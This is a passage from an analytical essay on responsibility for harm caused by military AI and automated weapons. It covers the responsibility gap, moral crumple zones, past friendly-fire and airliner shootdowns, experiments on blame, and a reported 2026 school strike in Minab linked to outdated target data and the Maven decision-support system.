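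Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed. The amount of explosive, the range and an automatic shutdown after an hour limit the damage further. In Wood's view, a commander who ignores these precautions still has control but uses it negligently, like someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air.

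This is a good answer to the claim that a commander must watch a weapon to be responsible for it. It does not address Matthias's case, because Wood assumes that the weapon does not learn while in use. Wood also assumes that states and companies act in good faith, arguing that no rule would restrain them otherwise. That is reasonable when asking whether control is possible, but accountability exists largely for people who were careless or dishonest, and the army itself will hold the evidence of whether the commander knew about the bulldozers.

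Another proposal is that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would give the officer a personal reason to insist on better tests. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, any more than a false confession does. The arrangement works better if the officer instead accepts a duty to explain what happened and the possibility of losing the post. It would be worst if a junior officer had to sign to get the job, because the army would then be choosing a scapegoat in advance.

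*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) describes how the navy has long held captains responsible for their crews' failures. If a ship collides through negligence while its captain is asleep, she loses her command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler, writing in a book from a US Defense Department study centre, says that any accountability gap around military AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He thinks leaders are tempted to use software as a "moral car wash", so that a killing seems technically authorised and nobody has to take responsibility for it. In his view, a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it.

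Filler is right that fielding a system is always a choice, but a careful choice can still end badly. In the hypothetical bakery bombing, the army chose to use the software, but everyone had done thorough work and no individual deserved blame. His sleeping captain remains responsible in the sense that the task is hers, and she may lose it on grounds that would not justify sending her to prison.

These replies narrow the gap a great deal, but they don't prove that someone is to blame for every death. They leave open cases where a weapon causes harm even though people tested it properly, understood it as well as anyone could, and used it within its limits.

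### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that blame would fall on the nearest human, unlike the philosophers who debate the gap, whose concern is that no one can be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technological system by taking the blame. Elish thought this could happen by accident or by design, typically where control had passed to a machine but ideas about who was in charge had not changed.

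One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Much of the early blame went to them for this mistake, although the light was misleading.

In a crumple zone, unlike in diffusion, someone is held responsible for the harm. Both can occur in the same accident, because a tribunal that has convicted the operator may lose interest in the many others who contributed.

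A clear civilian example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The supervisor behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted her, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and software that was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because her job was to watch the road in case the system failed, but she was the only person to receive a criminal penalty.

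### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two older military accidents fit Elish's account less well than one might expect. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the system had used overly broad criteria to classify the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery was operating without communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path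 would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main fighting and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many more flights than missiles, even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

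The crews were in almost exactly the position Elish describes, with a minute to overrule a system the army had taught them to trust. Yet neither shooting appears to have led to a court martial. Accountability was diffused, in that the investigators listed causes in design, training, communications and doctrine, and no designer, trainer or general publicly answered for any of them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later wrote that tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war and that the army had not dealt with it. If so, there was no gap in blame either, since the people who knew about the hazard could have corrected the criteria or warned the crews.

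The same pattern may be common in current systems, which connect more people and software. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in AI-supported targeting as spread across several places and networked systems, and disputes that this is a simple problem with a ready solution.

In the second accident, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Captain William Rogers authorised the missile launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

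Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, reported that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the crew's errors to stress and to an expectation of attack that distorted how they read the data. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller consoles, and the navy's superiors asked for improvements. The only penalty proposed was a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The US government argued that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly over a battle. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

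The *Vincennes* crew had much more control than the Patriot crews. The correct information was on the ship, and Rogers had the authority to hold fire. It was therefore fair to attribute part of the error to the crew, which makes them a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Still, the finding that Aegis had worked as designed partly protected the system in the way Elish describes, because it drew attention away from whether the design suited a frightened crew.

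Responsibility was not entirely diffused in this case, because investigators traced the mistakes to particular posts, officers explained themselves, and their superiors judged them. A penalty was also possible, so the case seems to meet Bovens's definition of accountability. The forum was weak, however, because the senior officials who decided against a penalty belonged to the same government that had sent the ship to the Gulf.

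### What supervisors feel after a crash

Inquiries show how institutions assign blame but little about how responsible the supervisor feels, which may affect how carefully the supervisor checks. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after removing unusable data. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each, an alarm signalled a problem such as bad weather. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

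A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

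Participants with a single action decided faster and more accurately than any other group, though their accuracy is unsurprising because the only action available to them in those nine rounds was the right one. They also felt less responsible for the crash and less able to have caused, prevented, foreseen or understood it. Among participants who had a choice, having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility.

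According to the report's abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. It describes the difference only as ratings that "varied more" and gives no direction, so the study can't settle whether people shift blame to the machine when they lose the ability to choose. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

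Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against pseudo-choices that only appear to give the supervisor control. The tenth round, in which no available action could have saved the drone, supports that warning more strongly than their discussion suggests. Participants with two or more actions felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, although both groups were equally unable to prevent it. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on having options, whether or not any of them would have helped. An organisation could therefore make its supervisors feel responsible by giving them several options that don't work, and a supervisor's statement after an accident that "I should have stopped it" is not good evidence that stopping it was possible.

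The participants were volunteers with no drone training, and nobody's life depended on what they did. They also could not blame a commander, because the questionnaire covered only themselves, the system and its developer.

Soldiers may respond differently. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. An AI that recommended aggressive action and one that recommended caution both influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome, rose in the difficult cases. The responsibility soldiers report may therefore not match how strongly they experience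 an act as their own.

Rank probably matters too. Caspar and colleagues (2020) studied Belgian cadets and privates who could give another person a painful shock for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. Their results suggest that working at the bottom of a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when a person chooses freely, and that officer training may protect against this. If so, an army that has its most junior staff review targets is relying on the people least likely to feel that the decision is theirs.

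### How observers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Both made errors in the Tempe crash, and both do in any wrong strike where software proposes a bad target and an officer approves it.

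Kneer and Christen (2024) presented Sparrow's scenario to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. The human's position was different in the car experiment, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. The driver was present and had visibly made a mistake, while the people behind Sparrow's aircraft were at a distance from an attack that the machine had chosen. If observers are harsh on the last person to err and lenient towards those further back, blame will move down the hierarchy. Filler expects the same result for institutional reasons, with accountability concentrating on operators and decreasing among senior leaders. Neither experiment compared all these people directly, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

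In an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2019), participants read about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that superiors had approved but that endangered a child. They blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but showed no such difference when an AI decided. Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains this, because a pilot who fires is doing what his superiors authorised. Supervisors who expect the same reaction have a reason to approve a doubtful target even if they don't trust the software.

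### When each failure is likely

The military cases best support diffusion. After the Patriot shootings, investigators knew a good deal about who had contributed what, but nobody except the aircrews who were shot down suffered any consequences. This outcome seems most likely when the investigating body belongs to the institution that bought and deployed the system. Listing shared causes lets investigators recommend repairs without accusing a colleague. An armed force also has reason to protect the crews who operate the system, because it will soon ask other crews to fire under the same pressure.

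The evidence for moral crumple zones comes more from civilian accidents and laboratory experiments than from military cases. An operator is most exposed to blame when an outside prosecutor or an angry public wants a defendant, when the operator made a visible mistake, and when the surviving records show what the operator did but not what the designers knew. A military supervisor could easily be in that position, particularly if an ally or a foreign court demanded a trial, or if each approval recorded the name of the person who gave it. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases show only that blaming the operator is not inevitable, and two accidents in which a superpower investigated itself are little basis for predicting what other states will do.

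For systems already in use, a true gap in blame has the weakest support of the three. Hawley's account rules it out for the Patriot, and the *Vincennes* had the right information on board. The argument for a gap would be much stronger for a weapon that kept learning after launch. With a fixed system, an army that says nobody was at fault is claiming that competent people looked beforehand for the kind of error that occurred and could not have found it. It should therefore be able to produce the tests they ran and the warnings they gave the crew.

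## Tracing one failure: the strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the strike at 10.45, an hour after the air campaign began. A resident told Amnesty that at about ten o'clock staff had started calling parents to fetch their children. The US military opened an inquiry in March but has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

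Counts of the dead differ. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. This included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The list in EFE's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) has nine parents but adds up to the same total. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The Iranian broadcaster Press TV gave 168, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the toll above 170. One report from Iranian state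 media gave 168 children and 14 teachers. That is far more children than in the other counts, possibly because someone mistook the total for the number of pupils.

### What Maven does and what it leaves to people

US Central Command, the headquarters that carried out the strike, planned its attacks with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems. When a user selects a target, the software proposes which unit should attack it, from what direction and with which munition.

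From late 2024 Maven also included Anthropic's Claude. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Klare reports that by May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

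Maven is a decision-support system, so people still decide whether to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans retained the final authority over what to attack and when. People also have the less visible task of making sure the data are accurate. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

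It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Albergotti's sources thought that the military compound beside it was a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, and that it had probably come from a list Central Command had compiled over decades. They said the AI of early 2026 was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. If Albergotti's sources are right, Maven at most ranked and scheduled a target that people had already chosen. Either way, the false description of the building came from an older record.

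### The outdated record

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, supplied that record. Unnamed people familiar with investigators' preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the agency had labelled the school building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. The building had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. The school also gained three public entrances and a sports field, the nearby watchtowers were removed, and its walls were painted blue and pink.

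The people who maintained the record could have learned all this without secret intelligence. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found the school in a local business listing, and playground markings in satellite images from the months before the strike. The Washington Post's own unnamed sources gave a different version of the error. According to Newser's summary, they said the building was categorised as a "factory" and planners may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. The label was wrong in both versions, though they differ on what it was.

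Clerks usually had to recheck database entries by hand, and no clerk could recheck them all. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a central database, MIDB, that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The agency's leaders therefore knew, or should have known, that entries of this kind became outdated. Under Thompson's standard for foreseeable organisational faults, they can't excuse themselves by saying nobody predicted the mistake at this particular school.

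The age of the satellite images may not fully explain the strike. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But commercial images from 2018 already showed coloured walls and a football pitch, according to i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران* ("How was a school in Iran bombed?"). If both dates are right, even the old imagery showed a place that did not look much like a naval facility. Perhaps nobody examined it closely, or the military label influenced how people interpreted it.

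### The note of 2019

One intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, and none of them updated the database either. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times both reported this account, which comes from unnamed officials. An unnamed source gave CNN a similar account, saying that another surveillance system had detected the changes and nobody had transferred that information to the target records.

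On this account, the analyst did the job, which was to observe and report. Like anyone who files a note, the analyst relied on the system, or on colleagues who used it, to get the information to the people who needed it. A more persistent person might have called the Defense Intelligence Agency and asked for a correction. It is not publicly known whether the analyst was aware that the two systems were separate, and the answer would greatly affect any judgement of the analyst's conduct.

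At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. Somebody was also responsible for connecting them, or for telling analysts that they were not connected. When reporters asked about these flaws and the delayed replacement, a spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work. That answer directs attention to the people who entered the data and away from those who decided how the databases would connect.

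### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, and that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left planners only days to assess and approve the targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to draw up a proposed target list. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays the same investigation.

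The president and the defence secretary were responsible for deciding how large the opening attack would be. They could not have known about one school, but they could have asked how many targets the staff were able to check. They relied on Central Command to tell them if that number was too low, and its officers were in a position to know because they knew who was on duty.

Giving 1,000 targets half an hour each would take 63 shifts, or three days' work for 21 people, so the pace was less of an obstacle than it sounds. It should not be impossible for a headquarters preparing for war to find 21 qualified people. However, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely fill such posts as early as 2017. A shortage that severe would have been a reason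 to attack fewer places on the first day.

American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Shanahan said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

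The most damaging claim appeared in July, when three unnamed sources spoke to CNN. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, that military officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, somebody knew that old intelligence needed checking and had the chance to check it. An investigator would still need to establish whether an alert concerned the school itself or thousands of old entries at once, since people learn to click through a warning that appears on everything.

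### The missing civilian-protection staff

Most of the people in this chain were looking for military objects, and the Pentagon had removed most of the specialists whose job was to look for civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports from an internal document that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Central Command's team went from ten to one. Cooper confirmed the cut to Central Command's team to Congress in May and said the other nine team members had moved to new positions (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

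According to Bloomberg's sources, no member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and propose less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review was the step most likely to bring in independent information, because a specialist asked to find the schools near a naval compound would have had a reason to look beyond the target database, and the school's website was public.

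That does not prove the old team would have saved the school. At half an hour a target, ten people would have needed 50 hours each to get through the first day's list, so they would probably have had to skip some targets. The one person who remained would have needed about three months. Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a fuller team would have prevented civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran, though they thought it could have made a difference.

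Hegseth's department made the cuts knowing that Congress had required the programme by law. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department was violating both its own civilian-harm policy and federal law, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. The Center had meanwhile built an AI assistant that reduced the time needed to prepare civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an army exercise, but that figure does not show whether the faster assessments found the same schools.

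### Reliance on Maven and the approval

According to officials familiar with the inquiry, the target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reconstruction, concludes that the same false assumption went uncorrected at every stage. These reviewers resembled the hypothetical pair who relied on the same faulty record.

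Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says Maven was never meant to do this. Whether the staff could have known that depends on their training and the software's documentation, neither of which is public. They were careless to rely on Maven for this if the manual warned that it did not check the age of a record. But if commanders or salespeople let them believe that it did, the question is whether those people were at fault.

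Albergotti's sources describe a check that might have caught the error. Reviewers look over the targets again in the last day or two before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they commonly request that computer vision software compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. By this account, the software compares images only if a person first becomes suspicious. If staff also assumed that Maven would flag any inconsistency, the lack of an alert gave them a reason not to be suspicious, and they would never have requested the comparison that could have corrected them.

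A military lawyer who reviewed a file describing a Revolutionary Guards facility could reasonably conclude that attacking it was lawful. The lawyer relied on the intelligence staff for the description, and the commander relied on both the lawyer and the intelligence staff. Under American doctrine, the commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Cooper's statement that humans decide is probably accurate, but neither it nor the press accounts identify the officer who approved this target. The press accounts also do not report how long the decision took.

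### Four accounts of the cause

| Account | Who gave it | Cause of the strike | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, September | Unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry | Several avoidable lapses, including old intelligence, haste and staff cuts | Some staff relied on it too heavily |
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or did not enter them in the database | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
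| Palantir | The company, on the record | Denies responsibility for the underlying data | No evidence that its software was at fault |
| Central Command | Cooper, on the record | No public explanation | Helps staff process data, while humans decide |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. All of them are compatible with a human failure to correct the record. Officials said much the same to The New York Times in March, calling the strike "human error in wartime". Bloomberg's sources add that people later in the process trusted software to detect that kind of failure, which is consistent with the officials' account.

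Bloomberg's version of what happened inside Central Command deserves more weight because its sources knew the inquiry's findings. Albergotti's account appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and several of its sources were explaining how such a target would normally reach a list. Still, outsiders can't check what Bloomberg's sources said against the inquiry document. Officials who opposed the staff cuts had a reason to stress them, and Palantir has a commercial reason to stress the data.

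Two of the anonymous accounts are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources describe people who were confident in the target and waited for software to warn them, while CNN's describe people who received warnings and ignored them. The sources may have been talking about different software or different people, since the officials who ignored an alert may not have been the ones who later reviewed the target. Bloomberg's account suggests poor training and CNN's suggests a deliberate choice, so the unreleased report's finding on this point would affect who should be held most responsible.

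### Nine months without a published finding

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. On 9 March, President Trump publicly suggested that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, the type that hit the school, though only the United States is known to use them in this war. On 19 May, Cooper told a House committee that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. He said the inquiry was coming to an end and promised an unclassified version.

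In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed part of the investigation. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that its report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Unnamed officials said the investigators had nearly finished several months earlier. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

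EFE reported on 27 November that the Pentagon was still withholding its conclusions, and it does not appear to have released them by early December. It is also not publicly known whether anyone has been disciplined. Press accounts of the inquiry mention no reprimand, dismissal or charge, but an armed force can reprimand an officer without announcing it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded sooner, in September, that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. According to Sputnik, the mission cited a failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the school was a military target. The mission's report is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished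 nothing for human rights". Iran has also started lawsuits in several countries, and their prospects depend on the law of state responsibility and immunity.

Congress has tried to use the annual defence policy bill to make the Pentagon disclose its report. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and giving the report to the committee would not in itself make it public. The Senate's draft seeks to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November.

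The elections may matter more than either clause. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the armed services committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The new chairs will be able to summon the officials involved. One Republican, Thomas Massie, has already introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles links the strike to Hegseth's removal of civilian-protection staff and senior military lawyers. In early November Massie hoped to force a vote on the resolution. An impeachment would be a forum in the full sense, but it would examine only Hegseth, the most senior official involved.

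In April the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the civilian-protection programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size, according to ProPublica (2026). The Pentagon still lacks a count of civilian harm, so nobody can say whether the Minab strike was a rare accident or the most visible of many. Cooper told Congress in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions, whereas Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The Pentagon had abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm the year before.

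### Diffusion, and the part the AI played

The Minab strike looks like a case of diffused accountability. Many people contributed, several of them had the means to prevent the deaths, and so far none has had to answer in public. Investigators have interviewed officers, so some may have answered to their superiors. This judgement would change if the investigators' report named individuals and the Pentagon acted on it.

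The claim that there was a responsibility gap is much harder to defend here. An analyst had found the error seven years earlier, auditors had criticised the database, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Even if CNN's sources are wrong about the warnings, the hazard was known and easy checks were available.

No individual has yet been wrongly blamed, at least in public, though the conditions for it are present. The easiest people to accuse would be the analyst, for not pressing the point, or the last reviewer to handle the file, for not doubting what everyone else had accepted. Neither set the pace, cut the protection staff or kept the databases separate. Albergotti's sources instead blamed the thousands of people who build target lists, which leaves a forum with no particular person to question.

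The AI did not originate the error, and similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, so a government can trace such a mistake to individuals when it wants to.

Maven probably contributed in two other ways. With it, staff could prepare a list of 1,000 targets quickly but could not verify them any faster, and commanders used the time saved to attack more places. It is uncertain whether Central Command would have struck the school that day without Maven. Maven also seems to have given some staff a reason to think that a check had taken place when none had. The evidence for this comes from anonymous sources, but it is consistent with experiments on automation bias.

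After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This suggests that a similar check might have been feasible before the war, although nobody has shown that it would have caught the school. The new functions also give reviewers more reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence. An outdated record that the functions miss could pass through the same chain again unless the contract and the manual state which errors the functions look for and name an officer who must deal with the rest.

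## Assigning legal responsibility after harm

Lawyers began publishing analyses of the Minab strike within weeks, long before any official finding. Some of these analyses appear to disagree because they answer different questions. A state can violate the law of armed conflict even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime, and a court martial can convict a soldier of carelessness that no international court would treat as criminal. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addresses only whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. Amann and Dannenbaum left American accountability for the strike to a second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

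An investigator would probably start with the duty to check a target, because proving a breach does not require proving anyone's intent.

### Failing to check the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and timing that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), by the retired US Army lawyer Orenstein, treats the article as binding custom. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so an investigator has to show that a check was available and that nobody made it.

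This is fairly easy to show at Minab. Orenstein points out that the school was a fixed building, that nothing prevented the United States from observing it, and that unclassified satellite images showed its new use. He finds the reliance on years-old data hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. He also finds a second breach in the attack itself, because the law requires that the target actually be military. American doctrine is more lenient and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. But whether that belief was reasonable depends on what the staff had checked, so applying the American standard requires examining the same evidence.

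Three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. By Orenstein's account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first, and the second hit that room. He wants the inquiry to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, since attackers must take constant care throughout an operation, not only when they approve it.

In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) also proposed questions for the inquiry. The introduction to his post includes the question of why Iran had a school beside a military facility. Defenders have a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where they can. Under the protocol, however, one side's failure does not release the other from its duties.

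AI affects this route mainly by changing which checks are "feasible". If software can compare old and new images of 1,000 buildings in an hour, a check that used to be impractical becomes feasible, and the law should then require it. An army could answer that running the software was its check, but this works only if the software was designed to find that kind of error and the staff had reason to believe it could. Palantir denies that Maven was designed to find such errors.

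Feasibility depends partly on the time available, and AI lets an army draw up targets much faster than people can verify them. If a court accepted the resulting shortage of time without asking who had caused it, an army could lower its own legal standard by attacking more places at once. It seems right to make much more allowance for a unit under fire with seconds to decide than for a headquarters that chose the size of its opening attack.

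### War crimes and honest mistakes

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) emphasises that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Article 30 of the Statute usually requires proof of intent and knowledge. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. They must also know the relevant circumstances. For Minab, a prosecutor would have to prove that some individual meant to hit the building and knew it was civilian.

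An honest mistake of fact is therefore a defence under Article 32 if it meant that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although an absurd one will be hard to believe. The number of deaths does not make up for missing proof of intent or knowledge, because the law almost always defines these crimes by conduct, as Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*.

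#### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person overlooks a risk that they should have noticed. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attack on civilians could be wilful if the attacker was reckless. In the *Bemba* case in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read Article 30 of the court's statute more strictly and excluded recklessness. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, questions whether the tribunals' judgments establish a general rule of customary law, since states, not tribunals, make that law.

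Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) objects on practical grounds to reading "intentionally" to include recklessness. Commanders sometimes lawfully attack a military target knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Under that reading, a prosecutor could charge them with attacking civilians without asking whether the deaths were disproportionate.

The objection is good against a rule that covers recklessness about deaths, but weaker against a narrower rule that covers only recklessness about whether the target is military. A commander who bombs a tank beside an occupied house knows that the tank is military, while one who bombs a building after ignoring signs that it is a school risks attacking a civilian target. A statute could punish only the second commander.

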